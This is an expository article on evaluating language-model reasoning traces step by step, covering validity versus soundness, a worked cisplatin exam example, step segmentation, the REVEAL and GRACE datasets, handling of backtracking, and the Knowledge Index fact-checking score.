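# Scoring the facts and the logic in a language model's reasoning, step by step

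## What a correct final answer does not show

A language model is a program that predicts text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might follow the text so far, and it writes by picking one token after another. Since about 2022, developers have had these models write out their working before answering. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to grade that working, distinguishes three parts: the query (everything the model receives), the reasoning trace (the text it writes between the query and its final answer), and the answer. A step is a unit of the trace, often a sentence or two, that a grader scores separately.

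Most tests of language models grade only the answer. If a test has $N$ questions, and $A_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$ and $A_i^*$ the answer in the key, then final-answer accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[A_i = A_i^*]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The trace appears nowhere in the formula. That is much of its appeal: anyone with an answer key can compute it for thousands of questions, and nobody has to argue about what good reasoning looks like. For a user who will only ever look at the answers, it may even be the right measure.

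A model can reach a correct answer through false facts, bad inferences, or luck (picking at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right). This is common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 collection of mathematics solutions with the errors marked, in which as many as 51.8% of the correct answers to olympiad-level problems came with an invalid reasoning trace.

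### Valid arguments and sound ones

Logicians distinguish valid arguments from sound ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. It gives the example of an argument that toasters are made of gold, that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and that toasters are therefore time-travel devices. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but it is unsound because the premises are false.

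The opposite failure, invalid reasoning from true premises to a true conclusion, is easier to miss. Take the argument that all popes live in the Vatican and John Paul II lives in the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. While he was pope, both premises and the conclusion were true, but the argument was still invalid, because the same reasoning would imply that anyone else living in the Vatican was a pope. A true conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the argument for it is sound. Unsound arguments often have true conclusions, and a test that checks only conclusions will pass them.

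This definition needs adjusting for medicine, because deductive validity requires the premises to guarantee the conclusion, and doctors rarely have that guarantee. Most of their inferences are inductive, which means, as Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* puts it, that the premises give some grounds for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A patient whose hearing fails a week after chemotherapy has probably suffered a side effect, but loud noise could also be the cause. A step in a reasoning trace is therefore valid if it follows from the question and the earlier steps, whether or not those are true, and in medicine "follows" usually has to mean "becomes likely". This means people can reasonably disagree about whether a medical step is valid, as they can't with the toaster argument.

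A grader can now put three questions to any step in a trace:

- Is what it states true?
- Does it follow from what came before?
- Does it bring the correct answer closer?

The right test for a step depends on its type. A factual step introduces a claim that can be checked against an outside source, such as a textbook, and that usually doesn't follow from anything earlier in the trace. An inferential step draws a conclusion from the question or from earlier steps, so the natural test is whether the inference is valid. Both types can also be judged on whether they make progress toward the answer.

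Lee and Hockenmaier arrive at nearly the same list after sorting out the field's inconsistent vocabulary. Their "groundedness" covers factual truth, judged only against the query and any documents supplied with it. "Validity" covers inference, and "utility" covers the contribution to a correct answer. They add a fourth criterion, coherence, which a step fails if it starts from something the trace never explained, such as adding 42 to 16 when 42 has not been mentioned. They concede that coherence is more subjective to judge than the others. Most importantly, the criteria are independent, so a step can pass one and fail another.

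### One exam question, worked through

One example comes from MedQA, a collection of problems in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *FairMedQA* (2025), a study of bias in medical question answering, reprints the question in full. A 67-year-old man with bladder cancer has had ringing in his ear for two days. He received his first course of chemotherapy a week ago, and a hearing test shows a 45-decibel sensorineural loss, which means the inner ear or its nerve is damaged. The candidate must say how the drug responsible produces its "expected beneficial effect". The options are (A) inhibition of the proteasome, which breaks down proteins in a cell; (B) hyperstabilization of microtubules, the filaments that pull a dividing cell apart; (C) generation of free radicals; and (D) cross-linking of DNA.

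The answer key gives D. The drug is almost certainly cisplatin, and the pharmacology is sound. *Cisplatin-Induced Hearing Loss, Oxidative Stress, and Antioxidants as a Therapeutic Strategy* (Rose, Croonenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the platinum in cisplatin bonds to DNA bases and links them, both within a strand and between strands. If the cell fails to repair these links, it can no longer copy or read its DNA, and it dies. The US label for cisplatin, as reproduced by DrugCentral, also lists cross-linking as the main way the drug kills cells.

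Option C, free radicals, is a distractor because it is a good explanation for how cisplatin harmed this man but not for how the drug treats his cancer. Cisplatin generates reactive oxygen species, a group of molecules that includes free radicals, and Rose and colleagues give them a major role in destroying the ear's hair cells.

Two traces, both made up for illustration, start from the same observation, that a chemotherapy drug probably caused the hearing loss, and end with the same answer, D. The two platinum drugs involved are cisplatin and carboplatin, which are closely related.

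| Trace | Step | True? | Follows? | Brings D closer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Cisplatin damages hearing more often than carboplatin | Yes | Outside fact | Yes |
| Sound | So he probably received cisplatin | Very likely | Yes | Yes |
| Sound | Cisplatin enters the body through a vein | Yes | Outside fact | No |
| Sound | Cisplatin cross-links DNA | Yes | Outside fact | Yes, decisively |
| Lucky | Carboplatin damages hearing more often than cisplatin | No | Outside fact | Yes |
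| Lucky | So he probably received carboplatin | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky | Carboplatin cross-links DNA | Yes | Outside fact | Yes, decisively |

The step about the vein is true, but it doesn't help a reader choose among the four options. eviQ, an Australian library of cancer treatment protocols, lists cisplatin as a 60-minute intravenous infusion for patients like this one. Real traces contain similar padding. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) prints several traces for this same question. One includes the remark that the drug treats many solid tumors, while another gets from hearing loss to cross-linked DNA in two sentences.

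The false step in the lucky trace helps the model reach the correct answer, even though the evidence clearly contradicts it. Rose and colleagues estimate that, worldwide, 49.21% of adults treated with cisplatin alone have hearing loss, compared with 13.47% of those treated with carboplatin alone. Accord Healthcare's *CARBOplatin Injection, USP* (2025), the US label for one maker's version of the drug, lists hearing damage in 13% of patients on carboplatin and 33% on cisplatin in a randomized trial in ovarian cancer. The step helps because it introduces a platinum drug, which rules out options A and B, whose mechanisms belong to other families of drugs. The error doesn't change the answer because the two drugs share a mechanism. The label confirms that carboplatin, "like cisplatin", mainly works by cross-linking DNA.

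Carboplatin is also a plausible guess, since eviQ advises doctors to consider it in place of cisplatin when a patient's kidneys work poorly. The reason given in the lucky trace is wrong, but everything after it follows logically. The toaster argument has the same structure, but the lucky trace's conclusion happens to be true.

Final-answer accuracy gives both traces full marks because the false belief in one of them doesn't change the answer to this question. But suppose the next patient already has poor hearing, and the question is which platinum drug would be less harmful to it. A model that relies on the same false belief will pick cisplatin, the worse of the two. A doctor who reads the trace for its explanation, not just its answer, is misled even on the first question.

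### What real traces get wrong

The lucky trace is invented, but models have produced similar ones. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace on a case of hearing loss after chemotherapy in which a model chooses carboplatin, then attributes the drug's action to free radicals and gives a wrong answer. If the model had given the correct mechanism at that point, the result would have been the lucky trace, with a perfect score despite the same doubtful choice of drug.

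Reasoning that reaches a correct answer can also contain a false step. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the reasoning of a model that uses a search tool to check medical reasoning. On the bladder cancer question, the model identifies cisplatin and correctly picks D. But it rejects option C because it claims free radicals are "not commonly associated with ototoxicity" (hearing damage). Rose and colleagues report the opposite. C is wrong because the question is about the drug's benefit, and free radicals account for the harm.

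A subtler case comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in *FairMedQA*, which adds social background to exam questions without changing the medicine and checks whether the answers change. In one version of the bladder cancer question, where the patient is a wealthy white man, GPT-4o answers D. It rejects C, free radicals, because they are the mechanism of the anthracyclines, another family of cancer drugs, which damage the heart but not usually the ear. That is accurate about anthracyclines, but it doesn't rule out C, because cisplatin also produces free radicals. A fact-checker would pass this step, and only someone checking whether the rejection follows would notice the error.

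In the other version the patient is a poor Black man, and GPT-4o answers C. Much of its reasoning is correct. It names cisplatin, explains that free radicals damage the hair cells of the inner ear, and even connects cross-linking to the drug's effect on cancer. It then confuses the drug's benefit with its side effect and picks the mechanism of the side effect. (One pair of answers can't show that the patient's race or income caused the error; the study's case for bias rests on its statistics over many questions.) Final-answer accuracy rightly gives this trace a zero, but it would give the same score to a model with no knowledge of cisplatin. More pharmacology would help that model but do little for GPT-4o here.

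*TARSE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same exam question to make this point about retrieval, which means looking up documents and giving them to the model along with the question. In its illustration, the documents are accurate, but the model still answers C because nothing marks which fact belongs to the treatment and which to the side effect. The paper's own system retrieves worked examples of similar cases and explicit rules for each step, on the theory that the model lacks the right rule at the right moment.

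### Training, and the split into knowledge and reasoning

Grading by final answers also affects how models learn. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model further to imitate worked examples. Distillation is a variant in which the examples come from another model, usually a stronger one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems itself, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, here a correct answer.

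In their medical training, Wu and colleagues used about 40,000 clinical problems with the reasoning written out for SFT, and the same problems with the reasoning removed for RL. In RL, an attempt earned 1 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so the sound trace and the lucky trace earn the same reward. SFT has a different weakness. The model learns to reproduce the whole text of an example, so an idle remark about infusions teaches it to make similar remarks.

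Finding out what such training does to a model's reasoning requires grading the reasoning itself. In June 2025, Wu and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz, Stanford and Tongji University proposed splitting each trace into knowledge and reasoning and scoring the two separately. Their Knowledge Index is the share of steps that agree with facts retrieved from an expert source, and their InfoGain measures how much the steps raise a language model's confidence in the correct answer. Like the table above, their opening example includes a step that helps although its facts are wrong and a step that is true but redundant. Of the three questions, the two scores cover truth and progress. Neither directly tests whether a step follows from those before it, which is roughly what "reasoning" means in ordinary speech.

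They chose mathematics and medicine because the two fields make different demands. Mathematics is the usual test of reasoning in language models, and its problems mostly require manipulating symbols and staying consistent. Medicine depends on facts from outside the question, and mistakes about them can hurt people. Both need several steps to reach an answer, so comparing them may help separate a model's knowledge from its reasoning. The fields differ only in degree, though. A proof may depend on a theorem that the model has to recall, and GPT-4o had all the pharmacology it needed for the bladder cancer question but got it wrong because of the word "beneficial".

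## Dividing a response into steps and telling facts from inferences

The Knowledge Index and InfoGain are both averages over the steps of a trace, so dividing the same text into steps differently can change the scores.

Suppose a model writes, in one sentence, that cisplatin cross-links DNA and that carboplatin damages hearing more often than cisplatin. The first claim is true and the second is false. If each claim is a separate step, the score is 1/2. If the sentence is a single step, the false claim makes the whole step false, and the score is 0/1. Merging true claims also changes the score. Three true claims and one false one score 3/4 as four steps, but only 1/2 if the three true claims share a step.

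InfoGain has a similar weakness. It averages the contributions of all the steps. Dividing the same text into more steps doesn't change the sum of the contributions, so doubling the number of steps halves the score.

### Sentences, blank lines and single claims

Researchers haven't agreed on what a step is. *TRACES* (2026), a study of stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation, finds four methods in use: splitting at tokens or sentences, splitting at paragraphs, having the model write a special marker between thoughts, and having a model divide the finished text.

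Most work splits a response into steps at blank lines, because models tend to leave one between thoughts and a program can find it instantly. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this practice with evidence from PRM800K, a large collection of mathematics solutions with human grades for each step, where line breaks often fall where a reader would see a new subgoal. The paper acknowledges that few studies have tested the choice directly.

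Blank lines can also fall in the middle of a piece of code, an algebraic derivation or a list of cases, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out. *StepWiser* (2025) describes traces where an explanation is in one step and its equation is in the next, so a grader gets an equation with no stated reason. *Reasoning Jury* therefore cuts only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) cuts at line breaks and then merges the fragments, using words such as "therefore" as signs that a new step has begun. But how often these words appear varies between models. "Therefore" is frequent in traces from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families but less common in those from GPT-OSS.

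With a rule like this, a score can depend on a model's formatting habits. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which repeated an earlier experiment, ran into this problem. The instructions told each model to put every step on its own line, but the program that divided the text looked for blank lines, so a model that followed the instructions could appear to have written one long step. The study excluded problems with fewer than two steps, which removed 185 of 1,319 math problems (14.0%) for one Mistral model. At the other extreme, the rule removed none. The original experiment, which used a different rule, also had no exclusions.

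This is a particular worry when comparing training methods, because training can change how a model lays out its text as well as what it knows. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that a trace's format depends heavily on the examples the model learned from, so the size of a "step" may differ between models.

Simple rules can sometimes divide a trace into steps well enough. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares a program that looks for transition words, numbering and punctuation with people who marked the boundaries of 350 traces by hand. The program's step count was within one of the human count in 91.1% of traces. Its boundaries had an F1 score of 0.87 (F1 is 1 for a perfect match and falls when the program misses boundaries or adds false ones). Using the human boundaries instead changed the classification of fewer than 4% of steps. This is reassuring for a study that counts types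 of step, but less so for a score like the Knowledge Index, where merging two sentences can turn a true step into a false one.

Splitting a response into single claims avoids steps that are only partly true. ReCEval (2023) uses units of roughly this size. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested how well recent models identify the claims that need checking, both in whole sentences and in single facts. Gemini-3-Pro did best in both tests, and accuracy was similar for both. Splitting everything into single facts took much more computing, however, so the study used sentences.

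Single claims also work better as units for facts than for inferences. "Cisplatin cross-links DNA" means the same thing outside the trace, so a grader can judge it on its own. To judge "So he probably received cisplatin", the grader also needs the observation it came from.

### Having a model make the cut

In *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to divide responses into steps, with one prompt for medicine and another for mathematics. The medical prompt specifies a numbered list of steps, each with three parts. "Planning" briefly states the step's main idea, "Action" describes in detail what the step does, and "Step_text" holds the sentence or sentences of the original trace that the step covers. For the bladder cancer question, the plan might be "identify the drug", the action might be "infer cisplatin from the hearing loss", and the step text would be whatever the model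 wrote at that point. In the paper's own example, a question about an elbow deformity called cubitus varus, GPT-4o divides the trace into six steps. The first introduces the characteristic of the condition, and the second describes how the elbow looks.

GPT-4o can keep an explanation together with its equation, and it doesn't need blank lines to separate the steps. But the prompt also requires things that the trace may lack. The plans must form "a coherent and logical sequence", and each action should contain specific medical knowledge or procedures. GPT-4o could tidy up a muddled trace to meet these requirements, or add a fact that the original model never wrote. The grade would then partly reflect GPT-4o's work. Because the source text is kept, someone could catch such changes by comparing it with GPT-4o's version, but Wu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

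A safer approach is to let the model place only the step boundaries. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) keeps the text of the trace fixed and has the model decide whether to insert a step marker at each possible point. The model can still misplace a marker, but it can't change the text. Each decision takes a single token, so the method needs little compute.

Another option is to train the model that writes the trace to mark its own steps. *StepWiser* does this with rules that define a good step as a complete logical leap or a self-contained part of the solution, which gives fewer steps per trace. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) replaced every line break in their training examples with a space, so that the old layout couldn't influence the new one. They then had language models divide the text again, and trained a small model on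 about 2,000 of the results. Training a model to mark its own steps works for producing training data, but it is less useful for comparing existing models because it changes the models under test.

Wu and colleagues never label a step as factual or inferential. The closest they come is in the fact-checking stage, where GPT-4o writes a search query for the medical knowledge in a step, or returns "None" if the step only describes the patient or does something similar. Under the prompt, a diagnosis based on medical knowledge counts as containing knowledge, so an inferential step such as "he probably received cisplatin" would likely get a query and be fact-checked, even though the main question is whether it follows.

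### The REVEAL protocol

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, had people sort the steps explicitly. Their dataset, REVEAL, is a test for verifiers, meaning programs that check reasoning. It treats each sentence as a step and asks four questions about it, in this order:

1. Is the step relevant to the question? An irrelevant step doesn't make the trace wrong.
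2. What type of step is it: factual, inferential or both?
3. If it contains a fact, does the source support it? A given paragraph of Wikipedia may fully support the step, partially support it, contradict it, or fail to support it.
4. If it contains an inference, does it follow from the question and the steps before it? Once an inference has failed, the correctness of the inferences after it is undefined.

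When a step mixes fact and inference, annotators assume one part is fine while judging the other. For example, a step might say "carboplatin damages hearing more often than cisplatin, so he probably received carboplatin". An annotator judging the logic assumes the claim about hearing is true and passes the inference. An annotator judging the facts ignores the inference and fails the claim because it is false. The step gets two separate verdicts, one of which a single label would have hidden.

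Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the logic label with a question about whether California or Texas has more people. The model puts Texas at 39.53 million and California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, and so is the answer. But the step that compares the two numbers is logically correct, because 39.53 is more than 39.24, so it is valid in the sense used for the toaster argument.

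The annotators answered the four questions in two tasks, one covering relevance, type and logic for the whole chain, and the other covering support. The tasks were separate because the two kinds of judgment interfere with each other. Checking a source means reading one paragraph closely and ignoring everything else, while checking an inference means keeping the whole argument in mind.

### What REVEAL found

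The main part of REVEAL has 704 questions, 1,002 answers and 3,360 steps. The questions come from four collections: yes/no questions that need background knowledge, questions that chain two facts from Wikipedia, questions about sports, and estimation problems such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three models from 2022 and 2023, including a version of GPT-3, generated the answers. Thirteen annotators did most of the labeling, and each judgment received five labels.

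The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for inferential ones. In 18% of answers, at least one step had no label that three of the five annotators agreed on. Jacovi and colleagues moved those answers into a separate set, so the results below describe the clearer cases.

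When annotators disagreed about facts, the most common cause was how much general knowledge to assume. Another was time, as when Maradona is "a soccer player" in the trace and "a former professional footballer" in the source. When they disagreed about inferences, the cause was usually a calculation or unit conversion that was hard to check. Better instructions might have settled some of these cases, but a program can't be expected to agree with human labels more closely than the annotators agree with each other.

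On the clearer cases, Wikipedia fully supported 43.8% of the factual steps, while 87.5% of the inferential steps were correct. Of the whole answers, 77.3% had at least one step without full support and 18.5% had a logical error. Facts may look so much worse than logic partly because their test was stricter. A factual step passed only if the search found the right paragraph, whereas the annotators judged inferential steps without outside evidence and assumed that the facts in them were true.

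Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of the unsupported steps by hand and found that only 19 were false. Of the 21 true ones, 13 had relevant evidence, but connecting it to the claim required further knowledge, such as that "ACM" stands for Association for Computing Machinery. For another six, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs. For one, the evidence didn't show which "Brown" the step meant. The last failed because of how the response was divided into steps. "Windmill dunk is part of basketball, not hockey" contains two true claims, and the source confirmed only the one about basketball.

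Unsupported steps made up 38.6% of the total. If the sample is representative, about half of those were true, which would add roughly 20 percentage points to the 43.8%. This correction is rough because the sample had only forty steps, ten from each collection of questions. Even so, it shows that reading "unsupported" as "false" would be misleading.

REVEAL was also meant to test automatic verifiers, again with models from 2023 or earlier. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the possible labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

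| Task | Best verifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source fully support the step? | A T5 model trained to compare sentences | 88.4 |
| Does the step follow from earlier ones? | PaLM-2-L | 77.6 |
| Is the step factual, inferential or both? | PaLM-2-L | 64.1 |

The T5 model that did best on support scored only 47.3 on logic. The general-purpose models had the opposite weakness on logic and tended to label everything correct. Sorting steps by type was the hardest task, which is a problem for any method that has to sort steps before grading them. The low score is partly due to the metric, because the "both" label counts for a third of the macro-F1 but applies to only about 1% of steps.

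The same low share suggests that REVEAL's traces are simpler than most. Its prompts encouraged short sentences that each contain one fact or one inference, and Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that sentences combining several facts, or a fact with an inference, would be harder to verify. Such sentences are very common in medical reasoning.

Dividing the answer into steps helped the verifiers. PaLM-2-L scored 61.9 when it judged a whole answer at once and 76.4 when it judged each step and rejected the answer if any step failed. The other three models in this comparison also improved. Some of the improvement may come from a bias toward rejecting answers, since checking every step gives a verifier more chances to reject and 80% of the answers were faulty. But PaLM-2-L also got better at recognizing the correct answers.

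### The same test with newer models

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected about 160,000 traces from ten models, including recent ones from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families. GRACE supplies the documents along with the question, whereas REVEAL searched for evidence after the model had answered. A step passes if each claim in it is directly supported by those documents or follows from them.

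People agreed much better on these labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 on whether a step passes and 0.75 on the type of error. Like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The task was probably easier, since annotators had all the evidence, chose between only two labels before naming an error, and could first set aside unsuitable traces.

The test set has 437 traces and 2,044 steps. In the two collections of Wikipedia questions, 44.0% and 49.0% of steps failed. In the two collections of logic questions from standardized exams, the rates were 29.4% and 30.8%. Pham and colleagues deliberately picked traces on which three judge models disagreed, so these aren't typical error rates for the ten models. Of the traces with at least one failed step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. That figure also comes from difficult cases, but it suggests that newer models still sometimes reach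 correct answers despite failed steps.

REVEAL labels each step as factual or inferential, while GRACE assigns each dataset as a whole to either a grounding track or an inference track. The grounding track has errors such as contradicting a document or attaching a fact to the wrong person, and the inference track has errors such as reversing cause and effect or concluding more than the premises allow. Pham and colleagues justify sorting by dataset with a sample of steps that a language model had flagged as faulty. At least 98% of the errors on the exam questions were failures of reasoning, and at least 97% of those on the Wikipedia questions came from mishandled evidence.

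That shortcut works when the datasets are so different. It wouldn't work for medicine, where one question can produce both kinds of error, as the bladder cancer question did.

### Errors that a model takes back

REVEAL's answers average 3.4 steps and mostly run straight from the question to the conclusion. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, many models have written much longer traces, in which they try an approach, express doubt about it and backtrack. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,236 of these, averaging 4,418 tokens. Splitting the traces at blank lines gave too many small steps for people to grade, so the researchers had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task. This gave about 16 sections per trace.

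Backtracking also raises the question of whether an error should count if the model later withdraws it. Consider a made-up trace for the bladder cancer question, scored under three possible rules:

| Step | Count every step | Leave out withdrawn steps | Once wrong, always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carboplatin damages hearing more often than cisplatin | 0 | – | 0 |
| Wait, that's backwards: cisplatin damages it more often | 1 | 1 | 0 |
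| So he probably received cisplatin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cisplatin cross-links DNA, so the answer is D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0/4 |

The strictest rule comes from mathematics, where a single bad line can ruin a proof. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give it a formal version. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the first $t$ steps of a trace contain an error, and 0 if they don't. Then

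$$y_{t+1} \geq y_t$$

so the label can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Their argument is that later steps inherit the error, which leaves no clear sense in which those steps are correct on their own. That is reasonable for a derivation in which each line depends on the one before. In the table, however, the last three steps don't depend on the false claim at all. Jia and colleagues limit their main analysis to reasoning without self-correction and deal with backtracking separately.

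Yang and colleagues propose two rules for traces that backtrack. Under "Error Propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong. Under "Error Cessation", a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. These rules give the labels in the table's "count every step" column. Yang and colleagues rank whole solutions by the grade of the final step, so an error that the model has properly corrected doesn't count against the solution.

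To test existing graders on such traces, they assembled two sets of solutions, one in which every step was correct and one in which the model had made mistakes and then fixed them. All the solutions had correct final answers. They then measured how often three process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, accepted the solutions as correct. On the corrected solutions, the acceptance rate fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for a Qwen grader, from 0.93 to 0.59 for one from Skywork, and from 0.79 to 0.27 for Math-Shepherd. These large drops count as failures only if a corrected solution deserves to pass, and under the weakest-link rule Math-Shepherd was right to reject most of the corrected solutions.

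Grading steps by the final answer can make a false step look sound. One common method has a model continue from a given step several times and treats the step as good if the continuations reach the right answer. But a continuation may reach the right answer by correcting a mistake in that step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find continuations that succeeded only by explicitly correcting the step, and doesn't count them in the step's favor.

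How much this matters depends on how often models correct themselves, and the evidence so far suggests they do so less often than their traces make it seem. He and colleagues found that about 67.8% of the reflections in the traces they studied were useless, meaning they didn't lead to the right answer. The team had selected traces likely to contain errors, so the share may be lower in general. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the reasoning before a model's first candidate answer from the reflection after it, and finds that training on traces rich in reflection improves the first attempt, not the model's ability to fix mistakes. *FoE* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model removed only a tiny part of its errors through reflection. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at correcting themselves.

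The right rule also depends on what the score is for. When judging whether a trace justifies its answer, graders shouldn't count a withdrawn error, as long as no later step relies on it. They probably should count it if the score is meant to measure a model's factual knowledge, because a model that has to correct itself about cisplatin seems less reliable on that fact than one that gets it right immediately. A single average can't serve both purposes, so graders could mark the withdrawn steps and report the score with and without them.

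Those steps can be hard to find. "Wait, that's backwards" is a clear withdrawal, but a model may also drop an idea without comment. It may write "suppose the drug was carboplatin" and then rule the drug out, which asserts nothing false. The decomposition prompt that Wu and colleagues used for medicine has no field for withdrawn or hypothetical claims. A false start therefore becomes an ordinary step and can lower the Knowledge Index, unless GPT-4o removes it while arranging the plans into a logical sequence. Either outcome would have more effect on models that backtrack often.

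## Checking the facts in a step against expert sources

The expert source behind the Knowledge Index (KI) in *Knowledge or Reasoning?* is a collection of medical textbooks. Once GPT-4o has divided up a trace, each step goes through three stages:

1. GPT-4o writes a search query for the medical knowledge in the step, or returns "None" if there isn't any.
2. A search program uses the query to retrieve passages from the textbooks.
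3. GPT-4o compares the step with the passages and decides whether they are consistent.

Let $t$ be the number of steps, and let $c_i$ be 1 if GPT-4o finds step $i$ consistent with the passages and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{KI} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i$$

The first step of the lucky trace for the bladder cancer question is that carboplatin damages hearing more often than cisplatin. A good query would ask for a comparison of the two drugs, and a passage with that comparison would contradict the step, so $c_1 = 0$. The last step, that carboplatin cross-links DNA, is in any pharmacology textbook, so $c_3 = 1$. The middle step, that the patient probably received carboplatin, is harder to score because no textbook covers this patient. If GPT-4o looks up whether carboplatin can damage hearing, it will find that the drug can, and will probably pass the step. If it looks up the usual drug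 for bladder cancer, it will find cisplatin and may fail the step. The KI is 2/3 if the step passes and 1/3 if it fails. The sound trace should score 4/4, so the KI separates two traces that have the same final-answer accuracy.

The first step could also pass by mistake. If the query is only "carboplatin hearing loss", the search may return a passage that correctly lists hearing loss as a side effect of carboplatin. The passage doesn't show which drug is worse, but a careless judge would accept it as support.

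Padding also raises the score. Adding three more true remarks about how doctors give carboplatin would raise the lucky trace's score from 2/3 to 5/6 without improving its reasoning.

### Steps with nothing to look up

A step such as "let me go through the options" gets a "None", which leaves $c_i$ without an obvious value. The formula still divides by $t$, the number of all steps, and Wu and colleagues don't explain what a "None" adds to the sum. Suppose a model writes ten steps, five of them with medical facts, and four of those five are true. The KI could then take any of three values:

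| How a "None" counts | KI |
|---|---|
| As a consistent step | 9/10 |
| As an inconsistent step | 4/10 |
| Not at all | 4/5 |

Only the last of these rules measures facts alone. Under the other two, a model's KI can change when it writes more or fewer planning steps, even if its facts are just as accurate. Wu and colleagues use the KI to compare training methods, and training can easily change how many planning steps a model writes. Anyone reusing the KI should probably leave the "None" steps out of both the sum and the count, and report how many there were.

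### GPT-4o's part in the score

GPT-4o divides the trace, writes the queries and gives the verdicts. If it has learned something false about a drug, that error can affect all three tasks. The textbooks prevent this when a passage clearly settles the question. Otherwise, GPT-4o can rely on what it learned in training, and the KI then partly measures whether one language model agrees with another.

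The usual way to find out how often this happens is to have doctors grade a sample of the same steps. The preprint reports no such check. Its KI values may still be good, but the only evidence about their accuracy comes from studies of other judges.

Only medicine has a KI, so the comparison between medicine and mathematics uses only InfoGain and final-answer accuracy. A KI for mathematics would be possible, since mathematics also has facts that a grader could look up, such as the formula for the volume of a cone, but it would probably cover fewer of the steps.

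### One fatal error in ten steps

The KI is a plain mean, so a trace with nine true steps and one false one scores 0.9 whether the false step gives the wrong date for a drug's discovery or a dose ten times too high.

One alternative is to take the minimum of the $c_i$, so that one false step gives the whole trace a 0. The REVEAL annotations treat an answer this way, and it is closer to what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a trace. But the minimum is far more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true steps, independently of one another. A ten-step trace with no false steps then has an average KI of 0.95, but the judge accepts all ten steps with probability only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. For a thirty-step trace, the probability falls to 21%. The minimum would therefore make models that write long traces look worse even when every step is true.

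Neither method accounts for which facts the answer depends on. The lucky trace fails the minimum test even though its false step doesn't make the answer wrong. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* also contains the opposite case, a trace that scores 1 by either method because every step agrees with the textbooks, even though its final answer is wrong.

### The method's origins in checking long answers

The KI adapts an older method for checking long answers. FActScore (2023) breaks a text such as a biography into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim, and reports the share of them that a reference source supports. SAFE (2024), released with a question set called LongFact, looks the facts up with a web search. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which avoids the problem with "None". The KI uses the same arithmetic, with steps in place of atomic facts and textbooks in place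 of Wikipedia or the web.

All of these methods grade what a model wrote, but none compares it with a list of what the model should have written. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) describes this as measuring precision (the share of a model's statements that are right) without recall (the share of the relevant facts that the model states).

Their own test, BeQu, measures both. It asks a model for everything it knows about a subject, drawn from 10,000 Wikipedia titles, and checks the resulting statements against the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Among 20 models, GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its recall was only 8.9%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9%, with a precision of 64.0%. (Recall is low for every model partly because the lists are long, with about 110 reference facts per subject, and many of those facts are minor.)

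Precision alone can mislead, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. With more reasoning effort, the model produced 23 statements per subject instead of 11, and its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. A measure like the KI would therefore give the model a lower score with more effort.

### Missing facts as well as wrong ones

For a reasoning trace, the relevant facts are the ones needed to answer the question, a much shorter list. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025) built such lists for 14,043 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to college mathematics.

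They gave four language models (GPT-4o, Llama3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4) each question with its correct answer, and asked for the facts needed to solve it, one sentence per fact. The models often listed the same fact in different words, so a program grouped similar sentences and kept the most central one from each group. This left 112,780 facts, about eight per question.

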